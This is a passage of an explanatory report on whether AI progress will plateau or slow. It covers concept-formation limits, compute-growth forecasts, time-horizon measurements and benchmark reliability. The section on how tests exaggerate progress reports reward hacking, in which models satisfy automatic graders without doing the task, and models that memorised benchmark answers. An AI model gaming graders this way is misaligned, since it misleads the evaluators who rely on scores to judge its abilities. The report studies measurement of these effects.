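Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as many tokens as today's models, but the text includes no science from Isaac Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

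It is plausible that a model trained only on text from before Newton could not arrive at relativity, but no person living then could have either. People took more than two centuries to get there, with new instruments, many experiments and many contributors who each added a concept. A fair comparison would also give the model instruments, time and colleagues. Nobody can run the experiment at full scale, because far too little text survives from before Newton.

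Even if the hypothesis is correct, AI progress might not plateau early. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier could hold a single AI system at about human level, which leaves room for progress up to that point. They add that large groups of such systems might still exceed that level. A system could also use existing concepts to prove open theorems or design new drugs, so such discoveries would not refute the hypothesis.

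The barrier would matter more for the speed of later progress. A system that proposes a new concept has to test it in the real world, and an experiment can run only as fast as the chemical reactions or living organisms it studies. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI progress could then be limited to the pace of experimental science, however fast computing grew.

### Two leading approaches that stalled

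Two leading approaches to AI have run into limits of this kind. The first was the perceptron, a simple learning network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. *The New York Times* called it the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

A perceptron with two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), multiplies them by weights w1 and w2, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold t. Suppose it should output "yes" only when exactly one input is on. When both are off, the total is 0 and the output must be "no", so t must be at least 0. When only one is on, the output must be "yes", so w1 and w2 must each be greater than t. When both are on, the output must be "no", so w1 + w2 must not be greater than t. But if t is at least 0, two numbers that are each greater than t add up to more than t. No choice of weights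 and threshold meets all these conditions, so training cannot find one.

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of the limits of single-layer neural networks. Adding a second layer can overcome these limits, but researchers had no widely known way to train one. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which makes this training possible by calculating how much each weight contributed to an error.

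Expert systems stalled for a different reason. Transformer describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out anything the doctors knew but could not put into words. The systems also failed on cases no rule covered, and people had to keep a growing set of rules consistent by hand. Companies lost interest in the late 1980s.

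Critics of language models can cite expert systems, a leading approach that had to be replaced and largely gave way to methods that learn from data. Their opponents can cite perceptrons, which recovered when researchers added layers and a way to train them. But even that addition took 17 years to catch on, longer than the period to 2036. Far more people and money now go into AI than in 1969, which should shorten the search, although most researchers work on closely related methods.

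### The alternatives under development in 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on world models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts his bet at $1 billion. He argues that predicting video pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose a ball reaches a fork and rolls left half the time and right half the time. A model that must predict a single image and is scored on its average error does best by showing a faint ball on both paths, which never happens. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), converts each scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. The summaries can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf. Training needs a safeguard because the network could otherwise reach zero error by giving every scene the same summary.

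A robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of JEPA, moved unfamiliar objects on command. According to Transformer, planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. JEPA also competes with generative models that simulate the world. Google DeepMind announced plans in 2025 to build large models of this kind, and existing systems produce photorealistic images. Such models can avoid the blur by generating one possible future at a time.

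In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) treat prediction as one element of a larger design. One part of the system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third controls when the system switches between them.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build systems that never stop learning. If a developer updates an ordinary network on one new example, the update can damage much of what the network had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable" and proposes two changes. Each weight would have its own learned rate of change, so that most weights barely move when the network trains on something new. The network would also keep receiving new units with random weights, and training would show which of them are useful. Sutton and colleagues have published continual backpropagation, an algorithm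 for the second change. He hopes to combine the two within a couple of years.

Javed says that developers could not add these algorithms to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, which he thinks will deter companies with products to sell. The coding tool Cursor already uses a more limited kind of continual learning, updating its autocomplete model with data from many users at once. Javed accepts that this counts as continual learning, but calls it very inefficient for someone who wants to teach a model something specific.

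Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is investigating how to make generalisation reliable. It had raised $3 billion by late 2025, which Patel estimated was less than OpenAI alone spends on experiments in a year. Sutskever replied that researchers do not need the largest computers to show that a new idea works. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era, on two graphics chips, and the experiments in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used at most 64. But Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that people adopted the transformer widely only after it kept working at larger and larger scales.

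### When a ceiling would become a plateau

AI can keep advancing after one method reaches its limit. In late 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter reported signs that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, but did not treat this as a general failure of deep learning, because OpenAI's o1 model had improved by reasoning for longer.

Genewein and colleagues also see relatively broad agreement that today's main recipe, which leaves a model's weights fixed after training, is not enough for human-level AGI. They still think the missing parts could be added step by step, and many researchers are working on memory and continual learning for current models. Such additions might not fix every flaw. If training on data collected in advance cannot teach a model to act well or to estimate its own uncertainty, developers may have to replace the core of the recipe.

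The critics do not predict a long halt. Sutskever expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", though he thinks the companies that use them could still earn enormous revenue. He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. If every year in that range were equally likely, the chance of such a system by the end of 2036 would be about 40%. Sutton thinks his own goal is within reach.

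A plateau would require current methods to stop producing progress before a replacement is ready. The gap could last for years if Sutskever is right that there are now more companies than ideas. It would probably shorten once one company succeeded. Sutskever thinks rivals would not know how the new system worked, but would know that a different approach was possible and try to work it out.

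## The case that progress will slow as compute growth slows

AI progress could slow even if current methods keep working. Developers have enlarged their training runs mainly by spending more each year. That spending has grown far faster than the world economy, and it can't keep doing so for another decade. On this view, scaling laws still hold and models keep improving, but once budgets level off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper.

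### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, estimated when the slowdown might happen by comparing the chip clusters used for successive generations of frontier models and extending the trend.

| Year | Cluster | Compute of one training run | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $4–5 billion |
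| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | if the trend continues | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | $140 billion |
| 2030 | if the trend continues | 6 × 10^29 FLOP | $770 billion |

The clusters became about 3.55 times as fast each year. Their cost rose 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold. Nesov considers the 2028 cluster borderline plausible, but thinks the 2030 one probably can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If costs kept rising 2.35-fold a year, a cluster in 2036 would cost about $130 trillion, roughly the world's current annual output.

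If budgets stop growing, compute grows 1.4-fold a year. A tenfold increase then takes almost seven years instead of less than two. Training compute would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov describes a scenario in which reinforcement learning fails to create broad new abilities at scale and nothing else transforms the field. He doesn't particularly expect this, but says he can't confidently rule it out.

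Readers of the post disputed the numbers more than the argument. One pointed out that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink and chip production would keep growing. Nesov accepted that the largest AI companies' budgets might still rise somewhat, and the two agreed on growth of about 1.55-fold a year, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Another reader worried that chips would stop getting cheaper if chipmakers' research budgets levelled off too.

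Compute growth could also slow before the money runs out, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next stage therefore wait longer each time. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to around 2035.

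### A model that links compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what slower compute growth would do to capabilities. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, A, by running experiments:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute used for experiments and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising, but its growth rate would fall towards zero. A can grow at a constant rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means A grows at λ/β times the rate of E.

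The model also assumes that training and experiments take fixed shares of research compute, and that the horizon follows a power law in effective compute, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The most debatable assumption is that compute alone limits research on algorithms. This excludes self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up research even if outside inputs don't grow. Accounting for human researchers changes the result less. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if staff numbers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

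They tested the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation within the families, and for 94.9% after they corrected for Llama models of every size having trained on the same data. With algorithms unchanged, ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

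This supports the power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains level off somewhat at the top. It can't show that algorithms improve only as fast as compute grows, because algorithms barely change within a family. Both families also date from 2024, before developers put much compute into reinforcement learning. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which is another reason for caution because a model could cross that range with little extra compute.

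Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80% success by seven years. If the returns to compute are shrinking, as the levelling-off suggests, even a one-week horizon at 50% success would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

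Those dates are based on a seven-month doubling time, and horizons have since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling in less than four months. At that pace, models would get further before compute growth slowed, and the delays would be shorter. But the post predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of total compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the total.

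### How long a slowdown would delay a milestone

If the best model has a 16-hour horizon, a working month of about 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 13.5 months | 27 months | 51 months |
| Working year | 28 months | 56 months | 104 months |

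Assuming the horizon grows in proportion to compute, the middle column shows the effect of halving compute growth. The last column shows the effect of compute growth falling from Nesov's 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold.

The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If the horizon doubles every four months for one more year and every eight months after that, it reaches a working month after 15 months, only six weeks late, and a working year after 44 months, 16 months late. More distant milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the doublings they require happens at the slower rate.

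The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that changing the assumptions about how long tasks take people moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move each milestone by about five months if horizons double every four months, and by about ten months if they double every eight.

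### Why early data cannot reveal an S-curve

An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. In this example, both curves start at 1 minute and initially double each period, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes.

| Periods | Exponential (minutes) | S-curve (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 1.3 |
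| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 5.1 |

METR's error bars are about a factor of two in each direction. The exponential and the S-curve don't differ by that much until the tenth period, when the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. This is its inflection point, after which it gains fewer minutes in each period. The curves differ by a factor of about two at that point wherever the ceiling is, so early data constrain the growth rate well but barely constrain the ceiling. Measuring many models reduces the error, but a higher ceiling would still leave the early rows nearly unchanged.

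Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models in METR's time-horizon data and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and acknowledged that the data alone can't rule out either curve. Their S-curve fitted more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured the S-curve because they had minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had minimised errors in its logarithm.

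Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes how the next model was far above their curve. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. As one levels off, the next can keep the horizon growing almost exponentially. They put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and argued that progress would then plateau without another breakthrough of similar size. Whether progress slows would then depend on future inventions, which can't be predicted by fitting curves to existing data.

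Alexander points out that forecasters of solar power and birth rates spent years wrongly predicting that a trend was about to flatten. He suggests assuming that a trend whose causes nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. For AI that means about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two and a 41% chance that it lasts another ten.

The compute argument identifies a cause of slower progress, the slowing growth of compute, so it can hold even if the data don't yet show a slowdown. Alexander himself notes that forecasters who model compute growth expect the current rate of scaling to last only another few years.

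### Efficiency, revenue and automated research

The earlier estimate for flat investment, in which effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year, assumed that algorithms would keep improving after spending leveled off. Whitfill and colleagues would expect much slower growth, because in their model algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, a 1.5-fold annual gain from hardware brings an algorithmic gain of only 1.47-fold. Effective compute then grows 2.2-fold a year, or about 50-fold in five years instead of 1,800-fold.

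*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that most algorithmic gains don't compound over many years, because a technique that helps one generation of models may be irrelevant to a later one. It cites a comparison in which six years of improvements to the transformer design cut the compute needed only fivefold, or about 1.3-fold a year. That comparison leaves out some design changes and better training data. A reader replied that other measurements show larger gains compounding for at least three years.

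Even if the pessimists are right about algorithms, a slowdown would take time to appear. A reader of Nesov's original post guessed that if compute and hiring stopped growing immediately, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because companies would learn to use their existing resources better. The reader expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

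Rising revenue could also keep budgets growing. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025, while Anthropic's grew by around 800% and then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. Nesov's forecast applies only if AI falls short of transformative commercial success. He thinks a product that is mildly useful to everyone might earn about $100 billion a year, which would not pay for a $770 billion cluster. AI that could do a substantial share of human jobs might earn trillions. Revenue growth would only postpone the slowdown, however, because a budget that more than doubles every year would eventually outgrow the economy.

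AI may also take over enough of the research to weaken the link between compute and progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use.

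That is evidence that progress is not strictly proportional to compute. However, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check.

### What the position implies for 2030 to 2036

If budgets level off in 2028, training compute will grow 15-fold by 2036 if it increases by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 33-fold if the factor is 1.55. At the old rate, it would have grown 25,000-fold. The slowdown could start a little later, since *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts fairly fast growth until sometime between 2029 and 2031.

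The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use imply that the horizon would become 11 to 22 times as long over those eight years. If the best model in 2028 could do tasks that take a person a month, the best model in 2036 could do tasks that take one to two years. The horizon would keep growing, but more slowly, doubling about every two years. The gain in any single year would be smaller than METR's current error bars, so progress could appear to have stopped.

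On this view, the level AI reaches before the slowdown is especially important. Nesov argues that if AI has not crossed a transformative threshold by the time scaling slows, it becomes less likely to cross one in any given year after that. An ability that just misses 2030 might then take most of the following decade to arrive.

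## Whether AI progress levelled off between 2024 and 2026

A slowdown can look like a halt for a year or two, and observers have already reported a halt in AI progress twice. In late 2024, news outlets wrote that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped. In August 2025, GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap. Both episodes are tests of the three positions. If current methods had reached their limits, the models that followed should have disappointed too. If developers can make up for one failing input with others, progress should have continued through those other inputs. If the compute argument is right, there should have been no slowdown yet, because budgets were still rising.

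### Orion and GPT-4.5

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he expected a model called Orion to be significantly better than GPT-4. Employees who had used Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, according to a report by the news site The Information quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. It was better with language but not consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Anonymous staff said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* took Orion's results as a sign that scaling laws were breaking down across the industry.

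OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had originally intended it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement they expected from a model with that name. One critic of current methods called it "a nothing burger".

The reports compared models separated by different increases in compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On the slope that Mertens and colleagues measured, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 69%, and a hundred times raises it to 83%. So even if the scaling law held, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

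Matching GPT-4 early in the run is also unsurprising. If the full run used ten times GPT-4's compute, the first quarter of the run used 2.5 times as much as GPT-4. The rest of the run quadrupled the compute used, which on the same slope corresponds to a rise from 50% to 62%.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. The Llama models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and probably differ little in training efficiency. When their trend is extended to GPT-4.5's compute, GPT-4.5 falls on the line or slightly above it. Eight models from a different company can't determine the curve precisely, but the comparison gives no sign that it had flattened.

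OpenAI's problem was a poor return on its spending. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. A company that can get better code from a smaller model has little reason to train a bigger one, even if the bigger one improves as predicted.

Meanwhile, the best models kept improving. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September 2024, before the reports about Orion appeared. Between the releases of o1-mini that month and o3 in April 2025, the top ECI score among reasoning models rose from about 137 to 147, which corresponds to roughly two doublings of METR's time horizon. The gains came mostly from reasoning training rather than larger pretraining runs.

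The pessimists were partly right, in that models without reasoning improved slowly, although developers had also moved resources away from them. Epoch AI finds that these models have gained only 6 points a year since September 2024, while the frontier has gained 14.

### GPT-5

The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR gave GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, so the increase in the 50% horizon between them implies a doubling about every six and a half months, close to the seven-month trend METR had found for 2019 to 2025.

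One reader in that discussion saw the 25-minute figure as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress whose curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought an eight-hour horizon at 50% success was possible by August if very large reinforcement learning runs worked well. He concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but that there had been no very large jump.

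OpenAI had not scaled up the final training run for GPT-5, the model that led others to conclude that scaling was dead. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was concentrating on the stages after pretraining. Total compute, including experiments, probably went up, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale the later stages.

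GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger training run would have achieved, and better evidence of where OpenAI saw the best return on extra computing in 2025.

Progress appeared to continue over the following months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon reached four hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The curve that the reader had dismissed was only a few months too early. However, part of the rise came from changes METR had made to its tasks in between.

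### The measured record to November 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain because estimates for models from before 2023 are uncertain. Epoch AI found a similar change in METR's time horizons, which began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came before the press reports about Orion, but nobody could have seen them clearly at the time.

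| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | | at least 16 hours |
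| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a working week |

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index gained 17 points in 13 months, slightly more than Epoch's long-run rate. The horizons up to 2025 come from METR's table of January 2026, and METR later corrected an error that had made recent values up to 20% too high. The last entry is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) takes it from The Information's account of METR's 20 November update, which uses a newer set of tasks. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 to 40 hours in seven months, doubling every four months.

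Published doubling times differ mainly because they are calculated from different starting years. METR (2026) calculated 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, though the later start leaves fewer models to fit. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. All of these are shorter than the seven months of the old trend.

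Mathematics scores rose even more abruptly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

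The AI companies' own indices have also kept rising. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. That estimate includes unreleased models. The estimate in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, which excludes them, was 1.7 times.

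The claim that progress sped up at Anthropic is stronger than the claim that AI progress did not level off, and the evidence for it is weaker. According to Infobae, METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complains that the public version "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

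### How tests can hide progress

A test stops showing gains when models get nearly everything right. On the slope used above, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 95% to only 97.7%. A chart of scores for the model that started at 95% would look almost flat, although both models had improved equally. FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer show whether GPT-6 Astra's successors are better at mathematics.

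METR's task suite had a similar limit. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, so Mythos Preview's horizon could have been much longer than that without the suite showing it.

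Gaps in testing can also look like a stall in progress. The last listed update to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, added Mythos Preview. By then METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of work, and METR does not attempt to evaluate every model.

Faulty questions also limit scores. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. That is 82 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. After GPT-5's release, a forum reader pointed out that the best score was about 75%, well short of the 85% that *AI 2027* had forecast for that month, but the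 faulty tests may have put 85% out of reach for any model that solved the problems honestly.

FrontierMath had errors too, and Epoch's June 2026 revision addressed them in 42% of its questions. These errors can't explain much of the rise in Tier 4 scores. Even if 42% of the original questions had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would have solved only 8.6% of the valid ones.

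### How tests can exaggerate progress

Models can also score well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems during training. A model that has memorized the expected answer can pass even a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions, so the same benchmark can understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

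Some models satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Their decisions can change a model's time horizon substantially. GPT-5's horizons at release, 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, imply a fairly shallow curve of success rate against task length. If reviewers had found that a fifth of its successes on tasks near the 50% horizon were reward hacks, its success rate there would have dropped from 50% to 40%. Shifting the whole curve by the same amount would lower the 50% horizon to about 83 minutes.

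The choice of tasks matters about as much. GPT-5's horizon went from 137 minutes to 214 when METR moved to its new suite in January 2026, with no change in the model. METR says its new estimates generally lie within the old error bars, but that is mostly because those bars are wide. METR also thinks the human completion times it uses are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. If every time is too long by the same factor, the horizon is too high but its doubling time stays the same. If the error is larger for long tasks, the growth is exaggerated as well.

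More inference compute per answer can also raise scores, which partly explains the rapid rise of reasoning models on the ECI. Conversely, too few tokens can make a capable model look weak, so METR checks whether a model had enough to finish its work. A chart of top scores also does not show falling prices. According to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's own comparisons show GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reaching a given level of performance at a much lower price than Anthropic's models, although their highest scores are often similar.

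### Results on real work

The best evidence that benchmark gains overstate practical progress comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of the company's own research tasks that AI agents completed unaided. The last two rows below are estimates added to OpenAI's data. They come from drawing a curve of the kind METR uses through each month's two success rates, with tasks placed at the geometric midpoints of their time ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

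| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The time horizon on real tasks at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, but the horizon at 80% success hardly changed. The gap arose because success came to depend less on task length. In October, halving the length of a five-to-six-hour task raised the chance of success only from 35% to 46%. Something other than length was causing many of the failures, so dividing the work into smaller pieces would not have made the agents reliable.

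The kind of work explains some of this. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's tests had shown a similar pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

These calculations are rough because they use two points a month and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rates understate the gains.

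Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure, and he argues that the gap is growing.

Part of that gap was predictable. According to Naam, METR thought an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times faster than the people who set its human times. The 33-fold figure also depends on extrapolating from the ECI. METR's measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, four hours, is only 15 times as long as 16 minutes, although that compares different models. Adjusting this smaller gap for a tenfold difference in human speed would reduce it to 1.5 times. But ten was the upper end of the estimate, and the difference in human speed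 can't explain why the 80% horizon on real tasks grew so slowly.

Models have done poorly on some tasks that require judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Each result measures performance at one time, so neither can show whether progress on such tasks is slow or has stopped.

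User reactions are less systematic, but they support the same conclusion. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and most feedback has been negative. Altman said that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with. Fifteen months earlier, GPT-5 had also disappointed users despite improving on tests.

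### What the record rules out

Test performance did not plateau for a full year between early 2024 and late 2026, and measurement error is too small to hide such a plateau. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score runs from 151.5 to 158.4, or about half a year's progress. An error of that size could mask a stall of a few months, but a year without gains would leave the index about 14 points below its trend. Time horizons and FrontierMath scores also rose over this period, by far more than their known errors.

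The two disappointments showed that a larger pretraining run may no longer be the best use of a developer's money. Reasoning models supplied the next gains, which favours the view that developers can get past an obstacle by adding new stages to training. This does not show that another stage will be ready when reasoning training reaches its own limit.

Critics of current methods have a stronger case than the benchmark charts suggest. The flat success curve on OpenAI's real tasks fits Sutskever's complaint that models pass hard tests but fail at basic things. But those who claimed in 2024 or 2025 that progress had already stopped were wrong on every broad measure available.

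These years do not yet test the argument that a shortage of compute will slow AI progress, because compute was still growing fast. OpenAI's research computing budget nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

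## Whether training data will run out

Pretraining needs more and more text as long as training compute keeps growing severalfold a year, but the supply of text is growing slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* puts the growth of web text at about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold.

### Why larger models need more text

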